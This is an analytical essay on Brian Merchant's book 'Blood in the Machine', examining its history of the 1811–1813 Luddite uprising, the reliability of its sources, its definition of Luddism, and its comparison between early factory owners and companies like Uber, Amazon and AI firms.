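# Brian Merchant's "Blood in the Machine" and its argument about Big Tech

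## The book and the uprising it recounts

*Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech* (2023) is a narrative history of the Luddites by the American technology journalist Brian Merchant. The Luddites were English textile workers who, between 1811 and 1813, broke machines and threatened the machines' owners in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Merchant argues that companies such as Amazon and Uber now treat workers much as the first factory owners did. Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 26 September 2023, and the British edition followed on 12 October.

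Merchant came to the subject from technology reporting. His earlier book, *The One Device* (2017), is a history of the iPhone, and he was technology columnist of the *Los Angeles Times* from January 2023 until the paper laid him off a year later. Floreani (2023) notes in *Justice, death or revenge* that *Blood in the Machine* opens with a list of "Persons of Interest", like the cast list of a play. Most of the short chapters that follow centre on one person, such as the Prince Regent, Lord Byron, the mill owner William Cartwright, the orphan Robert Blincoe or the young Yorkshire cloth worker George Mellor. George Yatchisin, in a review of the book, calls Mellor its tragic hero. Passages about the present interrupt the history. The last part is reportage, in which Merchant interviews labour lawyers, analysts and gig workers, according to the media scholar Gavin Mueller, whose *New York Times*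 review Business Standard reprinted as *The Luddites of Big Tech* (2023).

### The cloth trades and their machines

Before factories, most English cloth was made in homes and small workshops. Merchants put out the work and paid by the piece. On the 99% Invisible episode *Blood in the Machine*, Brian Merchant warmly described people working about thirty hours a week, taking breaks when they liked, keeping a garden, and having their children help with the spinning. *Engines of Mischief*, the historian Adrian Randall's chapter on the Luddites (2006), gives a harsher picture of the East Midlands, where the uprising began. Few stocking knitters there owned their frames. They rented them, and owed the rent even when they had produced no stockings.

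The Luddites' trade and grievance differed in each of the three regions, and the power loom was the machine they fought only in Lancashire. Several reviewers write as if it were the target everywhere. Kirkus's review of *Blood in the Machine* and Yatchisin's review mention no other machine, and The New Republic's *Can a New Generation of Luddites Take Down A.I.?* bases its account of the revolt's origins on the power loom.

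In Nottinghamshire and the surrounding counties, the quarrel was over the wide frame, which knitters had long used for pantaloons and other goods without complaint. Then some hosiers, the merchants who ran the stocking trade, began to use it to knit wide flat sheets, which were cut into stocking shapes and sewn up the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap and poorly made, and apprentices with little training could produce them. The knitters held that a charter from Charles II allowed only properly shaped stockings and even authorised the destruction of frames that made anything else. They were also angry about falling piece rates and about outsiders who crowded the trade by buying frames as an investment. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, concluded that scattered workers without a legal union broke frames to put pressure on employers, and that the Midland attacks were not directed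 against new machinery at all. Randall agrees that the first Luddites fit the later image of the movement least well, which is a problem for the book's presentation of them as the first victims of automation.

Yorkshire fits much better. Croppers there finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and shearing it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. Randall writes that the shearing frame threatened to destroy the croppers' trade entirely. George Mellor had just finished his apprenticeship in that trade.

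In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers opposed the power loom. Edmund Cartwright had invented one around 1787, but it became profitable for weaving coarse calico only by 1811. Merchant concedes that few were running when the anger began, but the weavers, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands, feared that the looms would spread.

That concession bears on the book's wage figures. Cleveland Review of Books' *A Real and Un-Automated Horse* quotes Merchant as saying that a Lancashire weaver's weekly pay fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 shillings in 1811, a cut of 44 per cent. A machine that hardly anyone had yet installed can explain little of that fall. Randall attributes much of the distress of these years to the war with Napoleon. From 1807 Britain's Orders in Council blockaded ports under French control. The United States objected and in 1809 closed its ports to British ships, which hurt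 Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool because both had come to depend on American buyers. Then the harvests of 1810 and 1811 failed to meet demand and food prices rose, so the 14 shillings also bought less bread.

The workers first appealed to Parliament. Old statutes restricted the gig mill, and the croppers defended them before parliamentary inquiries in 1803 and 1806. The larger manufacturers campaigned for repeal and got it in 1809. The law also forbade workers to form unions. The stocking knitters tried Parliament once more in 1812, after the worst of the Nottinghamshire raids. A committee led by Gravener Henson promoted a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in July.

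Merchant uses the life of Robert Blincoe, who was not a Luddite, to show what factories could do to the people who worked in them. Blincoe was an orphan who entered a cotton mill at seven and spent about a decade in forced labour there, which left him with mangled hands and scars from beatings. The chapters about him make the croppers' fear of the factory concrete, and Yatchisin found them the most powerful in the book. They are also better documented than many others, because Blincoe told his life to a journalist, John Brown, who wrote it up as a memoir. Merchant reports that historians think the memoir inspired *Oliver Twist*.

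### From Nottingham to York Castle

Frame-breaking began in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, early in 1811. At first the knitters only pulled out the jack-wires, which stopped a frame without ruining it. On 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. The hosiers promised to pay the old prices, but trade worsened and the promise collapsed in the autumn. On the night of 10 November men attacked the house of Edward Hollingworth, a hosier at Bulwell who had probably received one of the earliest letters signed "Ned Lud". Merchant counts seventy attackers with hammers, axes, pistols and swords. Gunfire drove them back and killed one, but they regrouped, forced their way in and smashed the wide frames. They left the ordinary frames alone but broke up the furniture in revenge.

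Within a fortnight the raids had reached Derbyshire and Leicestershire. Merchant stresses that the Luddites chose their targets carefully, and the Hollingworth raid supports this. By the end of November, though, they were also breaking frames used for work at reduced prices and some that women operated.

The government sent soldiers and then, in February 1812, introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a hanging offence. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation. Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords, asking, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" For Merchant, he is a sympathetic witness inside the governing class. Byron also had a celebrity's following, which Mueller thinks his defence of the workers helped to create. Despite his speech, the bill was law by early March. The town clerk of Nottingham had already warned the Home Secretary that it would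 backfire, because his informants would stop talking once their evidence could get a man hanged.

By then the revolt had reached Yorkshire. In Merchant's telling, Mellor read about the Nottingham revolt in the newspapers and decided that the croppers around Huddersfield should do the same. The two regions probably had direct contact too, since Randall finds credible, if sketchy, reports of Midland delegates visiting workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire early in 1812. On 22 February about a hundred men with blackened faces broke the shearing frames in two workshops near Huddersfield. Afterwards their leader called the roll by number instead of name. In March a party wrecked the tools of Samuel Swallow, asked him for arms and wished him goodnight. By early April most of the small workshops had taken down their shearing frames or lost them.

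The big mills remained, and their owners had prepared. William Cartwright, at Rawfolds near Heckmondwike, had put up a breastwork of flagstones behind his windows and kept soldiers in the mill every night. On the night of 11 to 12 April, more than a hundred Luddites, led by Mellor in Merchant's account, attacked it with sledgehammers and axes. They failed to break the doors down and withdrew under fire. An EBSCO reference article dates the attack to 11 April, and Randall dates it to 12 April. Two attackers, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, died of their wounds. Merchant has said that the true number may be four, and Randall records trails of blood for up to three miles from the mill, so other men were certainly hit.

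On 18 April somebody shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. In the last days of the month gunmen ambushed William Horsfall, the owner of a fortified mill at Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. He died 38 hours later, according to Executed Today, a website on the history of executions. Merchant presents Booth's death as the cause of Horsfall's. Mellor had talked his friend Booth into the movement, and after Rawfolds Mellor "kind of goes off the deep end". EBSCO's article wrongly puts Horsfall's murder before Booth's death.

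The fight at Middleton, in Lancashire, was bloodier than the one at Rawfolds, though a reader who follows only Mellor may come away thinking otherwise. On 20 April the defenders of a power-loom mill there fatally wounded five rioters, and four days later a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton with some 170 steam looms in it. Merchant uses the Prince Regent's parties mainly as a contrast to the hunger in the north, but the Regent had a more direct part in events in Lancashire. The disorder in Manchester began as a protest against him. Local Tories had planned a meeting to congratulate him on keeping the old government in office, and a crowd of reformers and radicals wrecked the Exchange where it was to take place.

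Some later accounts inflate the number of soldiers sent north. The New Republic gives 35,000, more than Wellington had in Spain. Hobsbawm gives 12,000, and he compares it only with the force that Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808, which was much smaller than his later army there. A post on The Napoleonic Wars' page *The Battle Against the Luddites* quotes a Maitland family website on the general in command, Sir Thomas Maitland. The website lists 12,800 men under him, plus about 24,000 from the northern militia regiments. The 35,000 figure may come from adding the two together. About 12,000 is the safer number for the force deployed against the Luddites.

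For months nobody would name Horsfall's killers. Then Joseph Radcliffe, a Huddersfield magistrate, used the threat of hanging to turn one of the Luddites, Benjamin Walker, against the rest. The trial of Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith at York on 6 January 1813 took eleven hours. The three men were hanged two days later at York Castle without admitting the murder; Mellor was 23. Executed Today's *1813* records that fourteen more men were hanged on 16 January, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds.

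Most of the defendants were not executed, although Merchant told 99% Invisible that everyone else on trial "were all put to death as well". The preface to Sykes and Walker's Victorian novel about the uprising, *Ben o' Bill's*, gives 66 people tried and 17 executed, which matches the three and the fourteen executions. The court sentenced six to transportation, acquitted seven and discharged more than thirty.

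### How the book knows what Mellor said

Merchant acknowledges that the Luddites "left very little trace". Historians work from the Luddites' threatening letters, the reports of the magistrates who hunted them, newspapers, and stories that families and neighbours passed down. Few of Mellor's own words survive. He spent almost three months in prison and, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013), refused to tell the authorities anything. A reporter recorded his words on the scaffold, where he forgave his enemies "and all the world". Merchant closes Mellor's story with a letter from his cell in which, by Mueller's account, he asks for his name to be added to a petition for restrictions on machines.

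The historical record does not contain enough detail for a hero who argues, jokes and grieves across several hundred pages. For dialogue, Merchant relies on two much later books, Frank Peel's *The Risings of the Luddites* and *Ben o' Bill's, the Luddite*, by D. F. E. Sykes and George Walker, and he tells readers to treat it with some skepticism.

Peel, a local historian, published his account as a series of newspaper articles in 1878 and as a book in 1880, sixty-eight years after the events. He talked to old people who remembered them, which no later historian could do. But he seldom says who told him what, and he wrote scenes like a novelist. *The Centres of Yorkshire Luddism*, a website that compares the histories and novels of the uprising, gives an example. At the height of the Rawfolds attack, Peel has Mellor shout to his men to go round to the back, and Cartwright shouts from inside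 that he will meet them there. Contemporary newspapers report nothing like this exchange, which comes almost word for word from Charlotte Brontë's novel *Shirley*.

E. P. Thompson, the historian who did most to restore the Luddites' reputation, nonetheless defended Peel. In his introduction to the 1968 edition of Peel's book, he judged its general account of the movement around Huddersfield more accurate than those of twentieth-century historians who saw only an industrial dispute. Thompson's judgment is a good reason to trust Peel on what sort of movement it was, but it doesn't show that the dialogue in the book is accurate.

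*Ben o' Bill's* is weaker evidence still, because it is a novel. Yorkshire Almanac dates it to 1898. Its narrator is an invented Luddite who takes part at Rawfolds, escapes punishment and ends up owning a mill with machines in it. The preface calls the story "mostly true" without saying which parts. *The Centres of Yorkshire Luddism* reports that the historian Robert Reid found this claim "not only inaccurate but positively misleading", and the website's own checks support him. In the novel, Radcliffe kindly overlooks the narrator's crimes, whereas the real magistrate collected evidence from any informer he could find. The novel also has gentlemen watching Mellor's hanging from the upper window of a house, but the scaffold at York faced an open field that flooded too often to build on. There is no better reason to trust the novel's best-known scene, in which Mellor thrusts a starved baby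 in front of Horsfall on his horse.

One of the story's most quoted lines has this kind of origin. Horsfall supposedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. Kyle Chayka repeats the threat as fact in his *New Yorker* review of Merchant, which Portside reprinted as *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.* Randall writes "allegedly", and his footnote leads to Peel.

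Some parts of the portrait of Mellor are much better supported than others. His trade, age, conviction and death are well established. He probably took part in the murder, though the case depended on Walker, who accused his friends to save himself. His motive is much less certain. Peel, who was hostile to Mellor, gave him a "dark, flinty heart" with room only for his dead friend Booth. Merchant likes Mellor far better but tells the same story of grief turning to murder, and the three men who could have confirmed it said nothing. The arguments, including Mellor's quarrel with Booth over whether machinery could ever be a blessing, are the least certain. When Merchant writes that Mellor blamed the owners and not the machines, he is giving Mellor the thesis of *Blood in the Machine*. Mellor may well have thought so, but there is little evidence that he did, and the case for reading the Luddites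 that way has to come from what they wrote and which machines they broke.

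## What Merchant means by Luddism

Merchant calls his own version "true Luddism". He told Robinson in *Why You Should Be a Luddite* that Luddism "is about questioning who machinery serves". A true Luddite finds out where elites are using technology against people and organises with others to fight back. Such a person may like machines or build them for a living.

The definition assumes that the Luddites were not technophobes, and there is good evidence for this. They worked complicated machines every day, and at Bulwell they broke the wide frames and left the ordinary ones alone. Robinson cites an even better example from the book, a device that would have proved a cloth's quality by counting its threads. The workers wanted it, but their employers didn't because it might have made them pay more.

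Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' surviving writings, also denies that they feared technology in general, but he doubts that machines were the main threat to them. He points out that the uprising ended even though most of the machinery stayed. Soldiers and spies helped to stop it, but so did lower food prices, some concessions on wages and the repeal of the Orders in Council. If Binfield is right, a definition of Luddism centred on technology identifies the Luddites' targets but understates the other causes of their hardship.

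Merchant also excludes pastoralism, the longing for a countryside without industry. The knitters and croppers argued about prices, apprenticeships and who would control their work, and few asked for an end to trade. Still, his own picture of cottage weavers with short hours and a garden is somewhat pastoral.

### The letter of 1812

Merchant's definition draws on a letter sent in March 1812 to a Mr Smith, who kept shearing frames near Huddersfield. Writing as Ned Ludd, the sender ordered Smith to take the frames down or lose both them and his buildings. The sender added that the Luddites would not lay down their arms until the House of Commons passed an Act against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality" and repealed the law that made frame-breaking a hanging offence. Commonality here means ordinary people, or the interest they have in common. The wording implies that some machinery does them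 no harm, so Merchant can use it as a test.

The letter comes from Yorkshire, but the Midland Luddites judged machines by a different standard. According to *Luddites and Luddism* (Binfield, 2004), they appealed to the Company of Framework Knitters' charter from Charles II, which let the company inspect work, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold bad goods. In January 1812 they declared that the charter could overrule an Act of Parliament. They objected to the wide frame because hosiers used it to break the rules of the trade. Those rules protected buyers from shoddy stockings, but they also kept out "colts", workers who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship. The less skilled people who ran the machines they opposed, many of them women, were also part of the commonality.

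The croppers had no charter, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed the one statute that protected them. A leaflet that circulated in Yorkshire early in 1812 urged the "Public at large" to take up arms against the king, his son and their ministers. Mueller, in Business Standard, says Merchant is keen to present the Luddites as reformers, yet Merchant takes his motto from Yorkshire, where that description fits worst. The letter to Smith supports both readings, since its author threatens arson and asks for legislation.

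Defenders of machinery also appealed to the common interest. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a handbill of March 1812 whose author addresses each trade in turn. He tells canal-diggers that British goods sell abroad only because machines make them cheap, and that those sales pay for food. Spinners and weavers, he says, have the least right to complain, because machinery has quadrupled their number and lets their little children earn a living. His point about cheap goods is serious, though few readers now will accept the one about children. Merchant's definition has no rule for weighing the buyers' gain against the croppers' loss. The historian Richard Jones raised a related doubt at the bicentenary, when he asked exactly whose views the Luddites represented (University of Cambridge, 2012).

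In *Ned Ludd & Queen Mab*, Linebaugh gives commonality a much wider meaning, tying it to the commons, the land and customary rights that poor people shared. Parliament passed 25 enclosure Acts in 1790 and 133 in 1811, and Linebaugh counts the factory as a further enclosure because it cut industry off from the field and the garden. On this reading, the machine-breakers were defending the commons, which would help explain why hatters, shoemakers and coal workers joined them, as Merchant told Robinson they did. But the letter's author asked Parliament to deal with machines and hanging, not to return any land.

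### How the name became an insult

Merchant blames the use of "Luddite" as an insult on the people who defeated the Luddites. He begins with the newspapers after Mellor's hanging. Mueller writes that the period's elites saw Luddism as "tantrums against technology". Merchant follows the word to 1998, when Microsoft's lawyer, John Warden, told the court that the American government's antitrust suit was a return of the Luddites. The government had accused Microsoft of crushing its competitors and did not object to software itself.

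The insult had other targets in between. In October 1975 pressmen at *The Washington Post*, who expected to lose their jobs to computerised typesetting, damaged most of the paper's old presses, and *Time* called them "Washington Luddites". In the early 1990s politicians and newspapers used the name for French farmers who blocked roads over a trade agreement, although the farmers, unlike the pressmen, had not broken machines.

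In a passage that Karpf quotes in *we should all be luddites now*, Merchant observes that "Luddite" now means someone who blindly opposes technology and is "doomed and at least a little dumb". Calling Luddites "doomed" turns an argument about who should benefit from a machine into one about whether to accept the future. Merchant replies that the state sent troops and hanged people to protect the factory owners, so nobody can treat their victory as a natural development. He is right about how the uprising ended, but repression explains much less about why power looms and shearing frames kept spreading in the decades after the soldiers had gone home.

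Binfield considers it equally mistaken to use "Luddite" as an insult and to reclaim it, because both uses ignore the particular conditions of the 1810s. His objection would rule out any modern Luddism. The fairest answer is that Merchant is proposing a way to use the word, and historical evidence can make that use more or less apt but cannot prove it correct.

### Sale's neo-Luddism and Loeb's objection

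Others had reclaimed the name Luddite before Merchant. In March 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto, and in 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale gave the movement a history in *Rebels Against the Future*. In *The Neo-Luddites*, his survey of the movement reprinted by The Anarchist Library, Sale reports that Glendinning wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic, television and computer technologies. She did not think regulating single products would be enough.

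Neo-Luddites reach that position by arguing that a technology takes on the values of the society that makes it, and so has traits that no user can remove, however good their intentions. Sale cites the critic Jerry Mander, who held that a nuclear power plant would be dangerous, expensive and centralising even if saints ran it. Mander thought the same of bombs, pesticides and cars. In 1995, Sale drew seven lessons from the Luddites for *The Nation*. The first, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, is that technologies are "never neutral, and some are hurtful".

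Sale's main objections are that corporations and bureaucracies use computers to speed up inequality and environmental collapse, and that computers come between people and nature more completely than any other technology. New owners might do something about the inequality, but Sale thinks computers separate people from nature whoever runs them.

Merchant told Robinson that drivers could own a ride-hailing app themselves, that some such apps already exist, and that the technology doesn't require Uber to take so much of each fare. He could also imagine a generative AI whose makers asked artists for consent and paid them.

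Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, reviewed *Blood in the Machine* on his blog, LibrarianShipwreck, in February 2024. He used the 1812 Luddite phrase "machinery hurtful to commonality" to explain how Merchant differs from Kirkpatrick Sale, writing that Merchant stresses "commonality" while Sale stresses "machinery". Loeb objects that Merchant's emphasis leaves open whether computing could be reformed under other owners or would still do harm.

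The interview with Robinson supports Loeb's point. In it, Merchant says that politics are built into a technology "from the get go", but then describes the drivers' version of Uber as if the politics could be removed. Later he wonders whether facial recognition is "just a toxic technology", which is close to what Sale would say. These remarks are consistent only if some technologies can safely change hands and others cannot, and the definition gives no way to tell which are which.

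In the book, Mellor has the same dispute with his friend John Booth. As Floreani quotes it, Booth says that machinery might be "man's chief blessing instead of his curse" if society were organized differently. Mellor answers, "If! If! If!", and asks what use such sermons are to starving men. The words may well be a Victorian writer's, but the disagreement is real. Mellor does not deny that Booth could be right, but he has no time to find out.

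A cropper could take a hammer to a shearing frame without deciding what a better society would do with it. Merchant concedes that code is hard to smash. A company can run the same program in many places and restore it from a copy, so its opponents mostly have to regulate it, take it over or refuse to use it. To choose sensibly among these options, they need some answer to Booth about what a better society would do with the technology.

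### Whether Luddites have to break machines

Merchant treats machine-breaking as a last resort, and so as inessential to being a Luddite. The National Archives' *Record revealed* partly supports him, noting that the Luddites also wrote petitions, held public protests and sent letters to officials. But "last resort" slightly oversimplifies, since the stocking knitters broke frames in 1811 and then went back to Parliament in 1812. Binfield also lists attacks on machines long before the Luddites, by London weavers in 1675, stocking knitters in 1710, sawyers in 1768 and Manchester weavers in 1792. Machine-breaking was a customary way to bargain, and Mueller notes that many owners gave in on pay and conditions to save their machines.

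Mueller disagrees with Merchant about the present. The gig workers in the book want regulation and fair treatment and never turn to sabotage. Writing when Joe Biden was president, Mueller grants that this is a reasonable picture of American workers and that Biden was easier to persuade than the Prince Regent. But he suspects that legislation will not be enough and that "a few hammers" may be necessary. Merchant doesn't quite rule that out. He told Robinson that workers do not need hammers "yet", because they can organise, and The New Republic quotes a line from the book to the effect that some machines must be broken.

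The New Republic's reviewer objects on historical grounds that taxi drivers have not vandalised Priuses en masse and Amazon's workers have not attacked its packing robots, so their union drives belong to a tradition parallel to the Luddites'. "Parallel" is an odd word, since the same review names the early trade unions among the Luddites' offspring. Workers also broke frames in 1812 partly because they could not legally form a union. But the reviewer does expose a weakness, because if any organised fight with an employer who uses technology counts as Luddism, the word means little more than "trade unionism".

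Sale's example also suggests that smashing machines is a poor test of Luddism. He is far more hostile to machines than Merchant is, and Bauerlein (1996) reports in *The Luddites are Back* that he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage in January 1995, though as a performance. When Chepesiuk asked him about sabotage, Sale rejected it because he knew nobody who believed that smashing machines would slow the spread of computers.

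### The definition applied to three cases

Chris Smalls led the first successful union drive at Amazon, in a Staten Island warehouse in 2022, and Mueller considers him the book's closest modern equivalent to Mellor. It is less clear whether Smalls was organising against a use of technology. Amazon had fired him in 2020 after he led a walkout over protection from COVID-19, a demand that did not depend on the warehouse's technology. The union drive counts as Luddism only to the extent that the workers were also resisting the pace and surveillance that Amazon's systems impose. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which came too late for the book, is a better example. Merchant told Robinson that the studios wanted software to produce scripts that writers would then rewrite for a lower fee. The writers, who had no objection to word processors, won limits on that particular use of AI.

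In San Francisco in 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi stopped it until somebody removed the cone. Merchant admires the tactic. The protesters easily meet his definition of Luddism because they acted together against vehicles that companies had put on public streets without asking residents. The cone also works much as removing jack-wires did in early 1811. The protesters' reasons fit less clearly, because the group campaigns against cars in general. A taxi cooperative with the same vehicles would probably not satisfy them, and in that respect they are closer to Mander and Sale.

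Knox (2024), in *If only the Luddites had Won*, compares the Luddites to a different attack in the city, in which a Lunar New Year crowd burned a driverless taxi in February 2024 while onlookers cheered. The fire looks more like the machine-breaking of 1812 than a traffic cone does, but it fits Merchant's definition less well, because Knox describes revellers and mentions no campaign or demand.

In everyday speech, a teenager who gives up her smartphone is a Luddite. Merchant wouldn't call her one, even if she has concluded that the phone's makers profit from her attention, because giving it up on her own puts no pressure on them. Sale would, because he thinks abstaining is worthwhile in itself. He holds that every use of a computer draws the user further into the values of the society that built it, and he praises the logic of the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who writes with a pencil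 by daylight. A club of such teenagers comes closer to Merchant's idea, and would meet his definition if its members also tried to change what the companies do.

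## The comparison between factory owners and technology companies

Merchant's comparison rests on five premises, which he spreads through the book's history and reportage without numbering them. He gives one case from the cloth trades and one from the present for each. A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others.

### 1. Employers take jobs, and machines do not

Merchant sees the executives of gig apps as the threat to people's jobs. "Robots are not threatening your job," he writes in the afterword, which Knox quotes. He thinks cloth workers saw their situation the same way. Merchant told Robinson that when Edmund Cartwright showed some weavers his power loom and asked for advice, they wouldn't touch it because they knew what he wanted it for. They considered it theft to "take their bread" by automating their work for somebody else's profit.

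Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a modern case. Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss "AI washing" in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast conversation for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the term for firms that dismiss workers for other reasons and blame AI. If a company can cut thousands of jobs and blame AI that isn't doing the work, its managers are clearly the ones making the decision.

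Merchant concedes that competition complicates this. Once one factory was running, he told Robinson, "everybody else has to compete with that on price". A hosier who kept paying the old rates risked losing customers to one who didn't. Employers still decide to dismiss workers, so the premise holds as a claim about responsibility, but a single employer has less choice than Merchant's slogan implies. Frightening one owner achieves little unless his rivals are frightened too. The croppers nearly did this around Huddersfield in the spring of 1812, when they attacked the small workshops one by one. A law or an industry-wide contract can now put pressure on all the competitors without machine-breaking.

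### 2. Owners break rules and call it innovation

In Merchant's account, early industrialists ignored the cloth trade's old laws on apprenticeship and quality, argued that new technology had made them obsolete, and then got Parliament to repeal them. He told 99% Invisible that Uber and Lyft used the same strategy when they claimed to be technology companies exempt from local taxi rules. Uber therefore did not buy medallions, the permits New York's yellow cabs need, or treat its drivers as employees.

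Merchant adds that venture capital gave Uber an advantage no mill owner had. It let Uber go ten years without making a profit while it pushed out competitors, and Uber then raised its prices. Its low fares in those years are therefore poor evidence that it had found a more efficient way to run taxis.

But some of the rules deserved to go. Bateman points out that many passengers prefer Uber to taxis. In *A new tech rebellion is taking shape*, an excerpt from the book, Merchant regrets that cab drivers can no longer advance by saving up for a medallion. Yet a medallion was valuable because the city issued so few, which kept other drivers out, much as the stocking knitters' rules kept out people who had not served an apprenticeship. Merchant's better point is that a company that breaks a rule first and lobbies against it afterwards has made the decision for everyone, even if the rule was bad.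 This describes Uber well but Yorkshire in 1812 less well, because the repeal of 1809 had made the owners' conduct legal before the croppers attacked.

### 3. The machine need only be cheaper

Merchant told Bateman that the wide frame was not a great technical advance. It appealed to hosiers because it let them reorganise the job so that cheaper workers with less training could do it, which economists call deskilling. Merchant thinks the same happens in Amazon's warehouses and wherever managers bring in generative AI.

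Merchant's evidence about Amazon mostly concerns harsh treatment of workers rather than the loss of a skilled trade. Chris Smalls, who led the Staten Island union drive, applied for promotion dozens of times in five years and never got it. Kirkus Reviews repeats Merchant's charge that Jeff Bezos found it cheaper to keep emergency technicians on hand for heatstroke than to air-condition some warehouses. But packing boxes did not require seven years of training before Amazon, so the warehouses have more in common with the cotton mill where Robert Blincoe worked than with the wide frame.

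Generative AI fits the comparison much better. In the book, Merchant predicts that companies will find the pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E good enough, and that illustrators' rates will fall. He has since collected workers' testimony in "AI Killed My Job", a series in his newsletter. He told Charter that he had expected managers to use AI less to replace people outright than to extract more work and worsen conditions, and that hundreds of responses had borne this out. Willison (2025) notes in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* that the series covered tech workers, translators and artists before it reached twelve copywriters, one of whom described being reduced to editing AI output. Translators told Merchant much the same. He explains that their pay falls because, once the job is to check a machine's draft, the employer can argue that it no longer needs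 a skilled translator. Illustrators lost the unglamorous work that had paid their rent, such as pictures for internal presentations and company magazines.

Merchant calls his sample "a little bit self selecting", which understates the problem. He asked to hear from people affected by AI, under a title that made clear what kind of story he wanted, so a copywriter whose income had gone up had little reason to write in. The testimonies are good evidence of how deskilling happens, but not of how common it is or whether it is more common than outright replacement.

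Broader figures help only a little. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 per cent in just over a year. Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, with no general recession to explain the losses. Politano warns that AI's share of the losses is extremely hard to prove, partly because media firms are reluctant to say they use it.

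*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) draws on employee reviews posted to Glassdoor. Of the reviews that mentioned AI, 81 per cent were positive in 2019 and 43 per cent in 2026. Only a fifth of the complaints were about fear of replacement. Other reviewers resented having tools forced on them or being watched. Directors and executives liked AI best and almost all insurance claims adjusters hated it, so Merchant concludes that people's opinion of AI at work depends on how much power they have there. Software engineers also leaned positive, although they are seldom in charge. This fits his theory if they can choose how to use the tools, but the reviews don't show whether they can.

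Most of Merchant's examples involve AI that does worse work than the people it displaces, but that gap is narrowing quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the best agent did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent.

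Merchant's premise that a machine "need not be better" still holds if the machine is just as good. But he also uses it to suggest that buyers get shoddy goods and that workers end up in worse jobs instead of none. The point about buyers does not apply where the machine's work is as good as a professional's. Merchant wrote in the book that DALL-E would not match a skilled artist for some time, "if ever". In the Carnegie conversation, in July 2026, he was still asking whether customers would put up with software that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

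The claim about worse jobs holds up better for now. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) writes that AI has not replaced workers by the tens of millions and that "it's mostly making them miserable". With the score at 41.3 per cent, a client still needs somebody to find and fix the other three-fifths, which is the sort of job his translators describe. The score has risen so fast that it would be rash to count on that job lasting.

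The Yorkshire shearing frame is therefore a better precedent than the wide frame. The croppers stood to lose their trade to it regardless of the quality of its cloth. Merchant can drop his premise about quality and keep the other four, since none of them depends on how well the machine works. He would then have to say what a skilled worker is owed when a machine does the job equally well.

### 4. The state takes the owners' side

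Merchant admits that nothing today compares with the soldiers and hangings of the Luddites' day, but he sees "a similar logic" in whom the law protects. He points to politicians who take donations from technology companies, to laws that weaken unions, and to California's Proposition 22, which let Uber and its competitors keep treating drivers as independent contractors.

Proposition 22 is an awkward example of the state siding with owners, because Californian voters passed it in 2020. The companies spent some 200 million dollars on the campaign, so the result does show the influence of money, but Mellor's generation of croppers could not vote at all. Merchant's own newsletter contains further counter-evidence. In September 2026 he reported that New York City had banned AI for about 600,000 of its younger pupils, and that California's legislature had passed 26 bills on AI and social media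 in the last week of its session. Unions were pressing the governor to approve protections against surveillance at work. Merchant treats all this as proof that public anger gets results. He is probably right, but a state that gives way to public anger is not simply on the owners' side, so this premise has weakened more since 1812 than the other four.

### 5. Nobody asks the people affected

Merchant says the biggest reason such conflicts keep coming back is that society still develops technology through a "profoundly undemocratic" process. Factory owners set up by a river or outside a town, often without knowing the place, and never asked the local workers what would happen to them. Today, he told RNZ, anyone who can raise enough venture capital to launch an Amazon or an Uber can build "a mode of work" that may affect millions of people. He expects more revolts for as long as technology is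 developed this way.

Customers do have a say, however, since they can decline to buy. Bateman put this to Merchant and asked whether the fight was between workers and consumers. He said human interpreters are impressive but expensive and hard to schedule, and they tire so quickly that a client sometimes needs two. He would be delighted to have a device that did the job. Merchant admitted that he was using Google Translate in France at the time, and that in Japan his phone had translated the buttons on a ramen machine for him. He approves of AI that opens a new market, such as translation for tourists who wouldn't hire an interpreter to order noodles. He sees a problem when it enters a market where people already earn a living. How to weigh the buyer's gain against the worker's loss there is "a million dollar question", and he said he didn't have the answer.

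Bateman pressed the point with the example of a grocery co-operative in his neighbourhood. He loves it and it pays its staff well, but he increasingly shops at a grim supermarket because the co-operative costs too much. Merchant called the example extreme and said that the world could do with less "cheap crap". That is easier to say if you can afford the alternative. The buyers of cut-up stockings in 1811 may also have known that the seams would split.

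Bateman also raised the concern that if one country restrains AI, others will use it freely and win. Merchant dismissed the fear of China as "90% plus specious" and said that the Luddites' England had no rival racing it to build power looms. But defenders of machinery did use foreign trade as an argument, as in the March 1812 handbill.

### Whether the two periods are really alike

Merchant's vocabulary makes the two periods sound more alike than they were. The New Republic's reviewer objects to his calling early factory owners "the first tech titans" and weavers who wanted a machine tax "some of the earliest policy futurists". Calling a mill owner a tech titan leads readers to partly accept the comparison before they see any evidence for it.

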